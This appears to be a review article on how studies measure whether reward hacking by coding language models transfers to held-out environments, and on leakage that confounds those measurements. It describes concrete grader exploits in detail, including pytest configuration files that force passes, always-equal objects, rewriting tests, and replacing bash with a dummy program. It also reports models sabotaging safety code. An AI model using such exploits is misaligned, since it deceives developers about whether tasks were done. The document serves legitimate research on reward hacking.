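# Leakage between training and held-out environments in studies of reward-hacking transfer

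## How transfer of reward hacking is measured

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system gets a high score from its grader without doing the intended task. It is common in language models that write code, because developers train those models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and there are often easier ways to pass a test than writing a correct program. In Epoch AI's interviews about building such training tasks, practitioners consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a mark of quality.

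To measure whether reward hacking transfers, researchers train a model in environments that reward cheating, then count how often it cheats in environments it never trained in. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues carried out the first such study in 2024. A rise in cheating may show a general tendency to cheat, or it may come from leakage. Leakage occurs when the two sets of environments share something that they are claimed not to share and that could produce the rise by itself.

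### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score the grader gives. The true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. A model hacks when it gets a high proxy reward without a high true reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a coding task simple enough for a program to compute both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. The model receives some numbers and must use each one once in an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22. One file, `solution.py`, holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and a second, `test.py`, checks the answer. An honest solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can cheat by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the check so that it always returns True. All three approaches pass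 the tests and earn a proxy reward of 1. The researchers compute the true reward from the original numbers and target, which they keep where the model can't change them, so only the honest solution earns it.

An older definition, by Skalse and colleagues, applies to whole policies (a policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs) rather than single attempts. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) restates it, a proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. To connect the two definitions, let $p_G$ be the probability that an attempt is correct and $p_H$ the probability that it is a hack. The grader accepts both, so the expected proxy reward is $p_G + p_H$, while the expected true reward is $p_G$. Training on the proxy reward can therefore raise the sum by increasing either term. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic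 Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the share of programs that passed a flawed test suite rose to 0.86, while the share that passed the complete suite peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12.

### The parts of an environment

An environment is a task together with its prompt, its tools and the grader that scores the result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), for example, uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Each problem has a folder with four files. `problem.md` contains the problem statement, a few sample tests and the instructions for submitting. `solution.py` is a template for the answer, `test_cases.json` contains the tests, and `test.py` runs the solution on them.

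The task is the problem itself. The prompt is everything the model reads about the task, and most studies generate prompts by inserting each task into a template with fixed wording and layout. The tools are the actions available to the model, which in EvilGenie are viewing, editing and running any file in the folder. The test harness is the software that runs the tests and reports pass or fail, so it includes `test.py`. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for something different, the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs and passing on its tool calls.) The grader turns the attempt into a reward. In coding it is usually a few lines of code that convert the harness's pass or fail result into a number, but it can also be a second model with a scoring rubric, which works better for open-ended tasks but scores less consistently.

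The remaining part of an environment is its exploits, which are usually unintended. An exploit is a specific way to obtain proxy reward without true reward, and the exploits available depend on everything else in the environment. In EvilGenie, a model can write the expected answers straight into its solution, have the solution read them from `test_cases.json`, or edit the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward signal from exploits of an under-constrained environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. *Maco-RL* (2026) contains an example of the second kind that better tests would not have prevented, in which a model that was supposed to repair a bug in Django, a web framework, instead used a Git command to look up the official repair in the project's history.

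### How the models learn to hack

Four training methods recur in these studies, and they differ in where the hack comes from.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, so researchers can supply hacks directly. Hacks can also enter the data unnoticed. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, which is a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it could not find a solution.

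Expert iteration trains a model on its own answers instead of demonstrations. The model answers each prompt several times, a grader picks the highest-scoring answer, and the researcher fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, including any that are hacks. The cycle then repeats.

Reinforcement learning with automatic graders works on the same principle but also learns from the losing answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the variant that most of the coding studies use, the model attempts one problem several times and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the weight

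$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and one passes by a hack, the hack gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update makes the hack more likely. If no attempt passes, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify only exploits that already occur occasionally.

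The starting point therefore matters a great deal. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on the data with 1.2% hacks, one of the other six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking in over 96% of its attempts. With the hacks filtered out of the fine-tuning data, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, similarly found that Qwen 3 models picked up hacking very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

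Synthetic document fine-tuning is a way around that difficulty. Researchers write invented articles or documentation that describe an exploit, and train the model on them as if they were part of its pretraining data. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) did this with documents about a test environment, then ran reinforcement learning with a prompt that never mentioned hacking. All four of their models learned to hack. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the method often, but not always, implants a genuine belief.

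### Telling a hack from an honest mistake

Outside toy problems, researchers don't have the true reward, so they need a substitute. The obvious one is a second, stricter grader, but counting every attempt that passes only the first grader as a hack overstates the number of hacks. EleutherAI built exploitable graders alongside a secure one and found that many of the disagreements between them came from honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed.

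Hu and colleagues count an attempt as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds one of three mechanisms in the code, the ordinary grader passes it and a strict grader fails it. The ordinary grader uses pytest, a standard Python test framework, which runs the submitted code and loads submitted files. A submission can therefore shut pytest down with a success signal before any test fails, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that rewrites the results. The strict grader calls the submitted function in isolation, without pytest, and compares its output as text. Both graders use the same test inputs, so a program with the expected answers written into it passes both and is not counted. Some of the Qwen models submitted such programs.

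Comparing files before and after a run takes fewer resources. In Countdown-Code, this catches every hack, because a model cannot hack without changing something it should have left alone. In other environments, a changed file is less reliable evidence of hacking. Google's Gemini deleted `test.py` in six EvilGenie runs, but its solution was correct each time, and Gabor and colleagues think the deletions were cleanup.

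The third method is to have another model read the solution and judge whether it is a hack. On the EvilGenie problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. The test was small, with 12 hacks among 308 solutions, and people mainly reviewed solutions that a detector had already flagged. Held-out tests, which the model never sees, worked less well than one might expect. In three cases, Claude Sonnet 4 passed them with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

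Even when every hack is correctly labelled, the hacking rate depends on the choice of denominator. Khalifa and colleagues divide confirmed hacks by the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every task gives no evidence about its honesty. Gabor and colleagues object to conditioning on success, because some models attempt hacks that fail. In transfer studies, a conditional rate can also rise when the model hacks no more often than before. Suppose a model passes 50 tasks out of 100, four of them by hacking, for a rate of 8%. If after training it still hacks four tasks but honestly solves only six, the rate is 40%. Honest performance on Countdown-Code did deteriorate as hacking set in, so a conditional rate needs to be reported alongside the pass rate.

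### The transfer experiment

The standard experiment has few steps. The researcher chooses training environments with known exploits and sets aside held-out environments, used only for testing. The untrained model attempts the held-out tasks and gives a baseline hacking rate. Then comes the training, and then the same held-out tasks again. Transfer is the difference,

$$T = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

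where $h$ is the hacking rate on the held-out environments.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They showed the models up to three test cases per exercise and hid the rest, and a judge model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests. The rate of such solutions rose from 0.04 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In training the models had mostly learned to override the checking code, whereas on HumanEval they hardcoded answers, which suggests to the researchers that the models had acquired a disposition to exploit the grader. That reading is reasonable, but the HumanEval tasks kept the task specification and input structure of the training problems, and the experiment does not show how much of the rise depended on those similarities.

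Other studies measure transfer to held-out tasks that differ more from the training tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training on code hacks alone raised sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, and that training on sycophancy raised code hacking from 4.2% to 28.3%. The increases are similar in percentage points (22.5 and 24.1), but the first is a factor of 1.6 and the second a factor of almost 7, so reporting only the ratio can make a similar increase look much larger.

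EleutherAI split its data by exploit type, fine-tuning models on 13 types and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The rate with the request mostly measures ability, so a study that claims a model tends to cheat needs the rate without it.

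A before-and-after difference also includes any effects of the extra training other than teaching the model to hack. The usual remedy is a control model that goes through the same training with the exploits closed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that a defensible report of a hacking rate should also state, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

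### Why the answer matters

If a model has learned one trick, developers can remove whatever makes that trick possible, which is tedious but finite work. The Maco-RL developers deleted the revealing Git history and leftover copies of the target code, and they protected the test files.

Patching one exploit may only move a model to another. Beigi and colleagues blocked some exploits in their training environment and saw models shift to whichever were still rewarded. Grading on the complete tests suppressed the hacking, but it came back quickly once the flawed reward returned. These results come from one kind of coding environment, so they are weak evidence about distant tasks, but they show how patching can fail. When a model looks for exploits everywhere, the remedy has to change what training rewards. Khalifa and colleagues tried a penalty for detected hacks on Countdown-Code, and as they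 increased it, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval fell from 0.38 to 0.15. A developer who misjudges which kind of model they have may patch exploits for months while the model keeps finding others, or may needlessly retrain a model that had learned only one.

Some transfer studies also measure emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The tests for it differ greatly from the training tasks. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users, according to Khalifa and colleagues.

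## When overlap counts as leakage

Training and held-out environments always overlap. Each contains at least a written task and a grader, and many pairs also share test software, prompt wording or exploits. This overlap is leakage only if the study's conclusion requires it to be absent, so a shared component that spoils one transfer study can be harmless in another.

The term "leakage" comes from machine learning more broadly. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) build on earlier work by Kaufman and colleagues to define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Their survey found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In their case study on predicting civil wars, complex models seemed far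 better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

Some leakage, such as testing a model on its training data, is a mistake whatever the researcher wants to claim. But Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. In one of their examples, a study of tissue images split observations of the same patient between the training and test sets. The study was meant to show that a model could predict gene mutations in new patients, but it tested the model on patients it had trained on. If the claim had been about further samples from the same patients, the split would have been fine. In a transfer study, a new programming problem that runs in the training environments' test harness is like a new tissue sample from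 a patient in the training set.

### Three claims about transfer

A rise in held-out hacking can support conclusions of different strength:

- The reuse claim: the model uses an exploit it learned in training on other tasks.
- The discovery claim: the model finds exploits it did not learn in training, in a setting that resembles the training environments.
- The general claim: the model looks for exploits in settings unlike the ones it trained in.

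The general claim is close to an older idea in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model a "general reward hacker" if it regularly hacks in a wide variety of situations, including ones it did not explicitly train on.

The table shows how much overlap each claim can tolerate, assuming that the shared component could have caused the rise.

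| What the environments share | Reuse claim | Discovery claim | General claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit learned in training | Part of the claim | Leakage | Leakage |
| Test harness or grading code | Acceptable | Acceptable | Leakage |
| Prompt template | Acceptable | Acceptable | Leakage |
| An exploit known from pretraining | Leakage | Leakage | Partial threat |

Even the reuse claim requires the held-out tasks to differ from the training tasks, because otherwise the model may just be repeating a memorised answer. If the model already knew the exploit from pretraining, the general claim is only partly undermined. Training may have made the model more willing to cheat everywhere, which is a kind of general tendency, without making it more likely to search for new weaknesses.

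How researchers split their environments limits which claim they can support. Beigi and colleagues separated their programming problems by ID, with about 3,200 for training and 449 for the final test, but both sets ran in the same kind of pytest harness with the same three weaknesses. Hacking on the test problems therefore supports at most the reuse claim. In their experiments with blocked exploits, the models switched to other weaknesses in a familiar grader, which comes closer to supporting the discovery claim. But the ordinary training reward left all three weaknesses open, so a model that switched exploits may already have practised the replacement.

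Evidence for the general claim needs held-out environments that look and work differently from the training ones. The transfer between code hacks and sycophancy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* is a good candidate, because the paper's detector results suggest that the two behaviours are dissimilar. Detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and needlessly long answers, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but reached only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferring to or from code hacks. A shared exploit is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in hacking, although shared prompt wording or the general effects of extra training could still contribute.

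Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested the general claim. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets with familiar hacks such as sycophancy, and it then hacked 2.6 times as often on four other datasets with different and more serious hacks. But all eight datasets contained multiple-choice text questions, and similarity between datasets seemed to matter. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on sycophantic answers alone, it earned more proxy reward on every dataset except code selection and email assistant, which they judged the least like the sycophancy data. The main experiment doesn't fully fit this pattern, since code selection had the largest rise in hacking of the four test datasets, at 19 percentage points.

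### The usual inference

The argument from a transfer experiment to a general tendency has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training raised the hacking rate on the held-out environments.
2. The held-out environments share nothing with the training environments that could explain the rise.
3. Therefore, the model acquired a general tendency to hack.

Researchers directly measure the rise in reward hacking in the held-out environments. They rarely test whether something shared with the training environments could explain that rise, which is much harder because they would have to check every component of both sets. The conclusion that the model has a general tendency to cheat depends on ruling this out, because a model that learned one exploit in training and encountered it again in the held-out environments could produce the same rise.

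The gap is easy to miss when reading several transfer studies together. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude that a local shortcut can turn into "portable proxy optimization", a pattern of behaviour that survives changes in task, format or evaluator. Their evidence includes transfer results from Denison, Taylor, MacDiarmid and their respective colleagues, which they discuss without considering what the training and test environments had in common.

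Khalifa and colleagues support the missing premise by arguing that their models used a different exploit on HumanEval from the one they learned in training. This addresses only one shared component, the exploit, and may not fully settle even that. Almost every time Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked Countdown-Code, it rewrote the check to always return True. On HumanEval, the judge flagged copied test values and also naive solutions that returned a fixed value such as True or False. A model that had learned to write functions that return True could therefore be flagged without finding a new exploit. Counting those solutions separately would show how much of the rise they account for.

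A more direct approach is to change one shared component and keep the rest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent in hackable coding environments. It then tested the model on ImpossibleBench, a set of ordinary coding tasks with tests altered to contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. It ran one part of the benchmark both with tools, as in training, and without them. If training raised hacking only in the version with tools, the general claim would look doubtful. But removing tools can also remove exploits, which complicates the comparison. For example, a model that can't edit files can't edit the tests.

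To check for effects of the extra training itself, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fine-tuned control models on helpful, honest and harmless answers. In most settings, these models also hacked more than models with no added data. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the models had learned how to answer that type of question. The hack-trained models still hacked 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best-performing baseline, so familiarity with the questions explains at most part of the rise.

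Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, with precise arguments for why their results don't suffer from leakage. They also warn that dependence between training and test samples has no general solution, because researchers may not know what their samples have in common. Researchers studying transfer face the same difficulty, but they can at least list the components they know their environments share and explain why each one could not have caused the rise.

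### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a model in hackable environments and tests it in 200 held-out environments, once in each before training and once after. The model hacks in 5% of them before training and 35% afterwards. This overall sevenfold rise looks like strong evidence of a general tendency to hack.

The researcher then runs, without changes, the exploit that the model learned in training in every held-out environment. It earns reward in 100 of them and fails in the other 100.

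| Held-out environments | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exploit still works (100) | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Training exploit fails (100) | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| All (200) | 5% | 35% | 30 points |

If a general tendency raised hacking equally in every environment, it would account for 5 points of the overall rise, the same increase as in the environments where the old exploit fails. The old exploit would account for the other 25. But with 100 attempts before training and 100 after, an increase from 5 hacks to 10 could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points).

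These results support the reuse claim well but are only slight evidence for the discovery claim. They are even weaker evidence for the general claim, at least until the researcher checks whether the environments where the exploit fails use the training harness or prompt template.

The split can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the environments where the old exploit fails contain few other exploits, even a model that cheats at every opportunity will have a low hacking rate there. The researcher therefore needs to know that these environments contain exploits the model is able to use. Reading the hacks in the environments where the old exploit works also helps, because some may use a different exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends against pooling distinct mechanisms, such as exploiting visible test cases and manipulating the execution environment, into one hacking rate. Here, the pooled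 rate of 35% does not describe either half of the environments.

### Contamination, leaked answers and planted leakage

Benchmark contamination occurs when test items, or close equivalents, appear in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that share a test problem's logic but not its wording (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They found such equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than about 6.5% of the equivalents.

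Contamination inflates measures of ability but may lower a hacking rate, since a model that remembers the solution can pass without cheating. Leakage between environments doesn't require any test item to appear in training. It can occur through a shared harness even when the two sets of problems are completely different.

An answer can also leak to the agent inside a single environment. In one case from *Maco-RL*, a model found the Django repair in the project's Git history. In other tasks, models copied the code they were supposed to write from a leftover build folder or a parallel source directory. An environment can contain such exploits without sharing anything with other environments, but they become a problem for transfer studies when similar leftovers exist in both the training and the held-out environments. *Maco-RL* reports that models retrieved leftover answers in both training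 and evaluation, so a rise in hacking between those two sets could simply be reuse of the same exploit.

In a third situation, researchers plant data leakage on purpose to see whether an agent will exploit it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents synthetic tables of data and asked them to build models that score as well as possible on a public test set. A second test set, which the agents never saw, showed whether the improvement was real. One of the tasks has rows that come from entities such as users or devices, and the value to predict is

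$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

A model that uses only the features $x$ can learn $\beta^\top x$ but not $b_e$, an offset specific to entity $e$, because the features don't contain it. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can still recover the offset by averaging the entity's training values. This doesn't work on the hidden test set, which has new entities. An agent that does this is exploiting the returning-patient error from Kapoor and Narayanan's survey.

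Another task has near-copies of the public test rows in the training data, so an agent can copy their values. In the last task the labels are coin flips, and an agent can consistently beat 50% only by fitting the particular labels in the public test set. Across seven agents, judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. A prompt warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

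The leakage in BaitBench is between two tables inside one environment, and the researchers know exactly where it is, whereas leakage in a transfer study is between environments and misleads the researchers. A study can have both kinds. For example, if someone trained a model on BaitBench's entity task and tested it on the near-copy task, the instructions and evaluator would be much the same, so the result could not support the general claim. The shortcuts are also closely related, since each involves looking up the values of related training rows. A rise in reward hacking would therefore be better evidence that the model reused a shortcut than that it discovered a new one.

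### Does all generalization rely on shared structure?

One might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because a model can only apply what it has learned to a new case if that case shares something with the old ones. A critic could therefore find overlap in any transfer study and call it leakage.

The objection is right about generalization, but environments can share features without leakage under this definition, as long as the model responds to the shared structure that the researchers say it responds to. All hackable environments have a grader that accepts some attempts that don't do the task. That feature can't be leakage for the general claim, which is that the model recognises and exploits such graders in many different forms. A model that has learned to add a particular pytest configuration file doesn't fit that claim, even if it adds the file on thousands of new problems.

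Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar difference in ordinary reasoning ability. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one it hadn't seen. Its accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, and the researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may be too hard to reveal a modest improvement. Fine-tuning on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain.

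A reward-hacking study could find real transfer to new tasks within one harness and none outside it. Sometimes a developer only needs to know about transfer within that harness. If a company trains and deploys its coding models with pytest, hacks that depend on pytest are a practical problem, and a claim limited to pytest environments is sound.

### A hard case: visible tests

Some overlap is difficult to classify. Suppose two environments are alike only in that the model can see the tests. In the training environment, the model earns reward by editing a Python test file. In the held-out environment, it writes database queries, and the prompt shows a few inputs with their expected outputs. Different software grades the queries, and the model can't edit any files. After training, the model more often writes the expected outputs directly into its queries.

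Even when the training and held-out environments use different exploits, harnesses and prompt templates, the model may have learned a rule such as "when the tests are visible, work on the tests instead of the task". This rule is broader than a single exploit but much narrower than a tendency to look for weaknesses in any grader. It would not help with an essay that a judge model marks against a hidden rubric.

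Visible tests count as leakage if the claim is that the model looks for exploits wherever grading is imperfect, because a model that had learned to look for them only when it can see the tests could produce the whole rise. They don't count as leakage if the claim is only that the model finds new exploits when it can see the tests, since that claim already assumes the tests are visible.

Hiding the tests doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both the cue that may trigger the model's rule and the expected outputs the model could copy. This kind of hacking would decrease whichever explanation is right. A more informative experiment hides the tests but leaves some other exploit open. If training still raises the hacking rate there, the narrow rule can't be the whole explanation.

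The HumanEval experiment by Khalifa and colleagues is a less clear example of this case, because it shared other features with training besides visible tests. They acknowledge that hiding the tests would rule out the exploits they studied, and they leave open whether their models would find others.

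## Shared grading code and test frameworks

Most coding environments check programs in much the same way. The harness runs the submitted code against the tests in a new process and checks whether they passed, usually from the process's exit status, where zero means success. An exploit that produces the success signal directly depends little on the problem, so it earns reward on any other problem graded the same way.

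Two of the exploits in Hu and colleagues' study can be reused across problems: ending the test process early with a success signal, and returning an object that compares equal to everything. A model that learns either exploit on sorting problems can use it unchanged on geometry problems. Even testing the model on a thousand geometry problems would mostly show whether it still uses that exploit.

### General and task-specific exploits

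*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) calls a hack, such as editing the grader or fabricating a results file, general if it would work on almost any task. A task-specific hack exploits the way one task measures progress. For example, in a task that measures the speed of a language-model engine, a fake engine can return made-up tokens, which pass the check for empty output and reduce the measured delay to about 0.1 milliseconds. Knowing this hack doesn't help on a task about matching captions to images.

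A single exploit can pass almost every task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which models repair real bugs from GitHub, without repairing any bugs. The model's repair and the tests run in the same container, and the final score relies on the test results produced there. The evaluator restores the official test files before testing but leaves any other files the model has created. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a nine-line configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass. They found eight recurring types of weakness across ten agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Their auditing tool deliberately searched the evaluation code for exploits, so these scores show that the harnesses can be exploited but don't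 measure how often models cheat.

Many exploits are specific to a single task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the official repair. Each patch depends on a gap in that task's tests, so closing the gap requires new tests for that task, which can be difficult to get right. A judge model reported that new tests had fixed seven hackable tasks, but they had fixed only one.

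*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that similar exploits recurred across tasks and benchmarks, so a fix to one task's infrastructure could protect others. These exploits included reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs with wrapper scripts. One task had three separate exploits: a fake system program, overwritten test data and hardcoded answers. A model trained on that task could learn an exploit that works almost everywhere or only a set of answers that are useless elsewhere, so knowing that a training environment is hackable is not enough to predict what will transfer.

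### Why training favours general exploits

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes an exploit more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. If the exploit works everywhere, every problem reinforces it. If it works on only a few problems, the model also tries it on the rest, where it fails, and the resulting updates make it less likely.

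Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, calculate how these two effects balance. In a simplified version, there are $N$ prompts, and the grader accepts a particular wrong answer on $m$ of them. Let $V$ be the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that the grader accepts. An accepted attempt scores $1-V$ above average, and a rejected attempt scores $V$ below average. If the model is equally likely to give the wrong answer on every prompt, and updates carry over equally between prompts, the net push on the wrong answer is proportional to

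$$m(1-V) - (N-m)V = N\left(\frac{m}{N} - V\right)$$

Training reinforces a wrong answer when it works on a larger share of prompts than the pass rate. With 64 prompts and a pass rate of 50%, a wrong answer that works on 48 prompts gets a net push of +16, and one that works on 16 prompts gets −16. When the pass rate reaches 90%, the answer that works on 48 prompts also gets a negative push, of −9.6. Only an answer that works on every prompt keeps a positive push until the model passes every time. A harness-level exploit works on every prompt if all the training environments use the same harness.

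This formula leaves a lot out. When Li and colleagues compared it with the exact effect of one prompt on another in their own model, the formula predicted the right direction for only 53% of individual prompts, while a version that allowed for differences between prompts reached 70%.

### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The model answers with two digits, so the researchers could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. In the main experiment, the grader accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer. The conditions ranged from a different wrong answer for every problem to the same one for all 64. The grader accepted one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem in every condition, so its error rate stayed the same.

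The researchers first gave the model some supervised training, including a few demonstrations of the accepted wrong answers. At that point it was right about 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers the grader accepted. After reinforcement learning, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose to 16.0% when a single wrong answer worked on all of them. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

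The share averaged 16.0% across ten runs but ranged from 2% to 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below its starting value. The table shows how the change in this share depended on the training method and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Adam is a standard optimizer.

| Training method | Wrong answer works on 1 problem | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
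| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +21 points | +87 points |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | −10 points | +66 points |

In every setup where training converged, hacking ended higher when more problems shared the wrong answer. Whether it ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate.

To find out how much of this came from shared parameters, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. The link between hacking and the number of problems that shared a wrong answer nearly disappeared. The copies' hacking fell by 9 points even when one wrong answer worked on every problem, so most of the drop for narrow wrong answers would probably have happened without shared parameters.

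Another experiment shows more directly, though, that sharing parameters across problems does suppress some hacking. The researchers fixed the starting model, made one wrong answer about equally likely on every problem and changed only which problems accepted it. Hacking fell by 4.9 points more in the shared model than in a model with separate parameters for each problem when one problem accepted the wrong answer, and by 6.9 points more when half did. The shared model suppressed the wrong answer in every condition except when all the problems accepted it.

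In the main experiment, hacking rose more gradually with the number of problems, because the starting model already gave each wrong answer mostly where it worked. Similarly, a language model that can tell harnesses apart might try an exploit only where it works, and then failures in other harnesses would do little to make the exploit less frequent.

The experiment also suggests that repairs to a grader should start with wrong answers it accepts on many problems. Li and colleagues built a grader that accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems and 64 others on one problem each. Removing the shared answer fixes as many errors as removing the 64 others, if each problem where a wrong answer is accepted counts as one error. But removing the shared answer gave 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for removing the others. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from about 8 percentage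 points to 38.

### Evidence from language models

The multiplication model is tiny, and the researchers planted its wrong answers. A "shared" error there is one identical string, whereas a harness exploit has to fit into a different program each time. But experiments with language models also suggest that consistent grader errors are the dangerous ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a grading error triggered by the word "python" that cut the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

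The shared grading component can also be a language model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with a larger Qwen model as the judge, and the training collapsed. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94.26% of the model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted in place of an answer. New questions graded by the same judge would not have exposed the problem.

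Li and colleagues contrast the Countdown-Code hacks, which work on every problem, with those in a study by Zhang, where the gaps in the tests differed from task to task. Zhang found that training did not increase the share of rewarded programs that were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that how many problems an exploit works on may explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but they have not tested this on language models.

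Breadth doesn't determine which general exploit a model learns. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model almost always replaced the check, but their Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the same task and penalised only replacing the check. The model stopped doing that but, on about 26% of attempts, deleted the part of the check that stops numbers from being reused. A held-out Countdown-Code problem rewards any of these hacks, so a high hacking rate there doesn't even show that the model kept the hack it first learned.

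### Varied environments with one rule in common

Training in many different environments should make it harder for one exploit to earn reward in all of them. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (July 2026), trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, this way, using only reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations or synthetic documents about exploits. The training mix contained adapted versions of existing coding environments and new ones built to be hackable in many ways.

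Earlier studies mostly used one to three exploits that worked every time, as in the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction of MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. A model can memorise such exploits and use them without reading the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted their models to have to reason about each problem to cheat, because they expected this to make hacking generalise more strongly.

In the researchers' synthetic environment, the tests ran differently from problem to problem, and models could not overwrite or special-case many of them. The only rule common to all the tests was that each was a command that exited with status zero if the program passed and with another status if it failed. Both models found an exploit that worked on every problem, although the researchers had thought none would. GPT-OSS replaced bash, the shell program that runs commands, with a dummy program that always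 exits with status zero.

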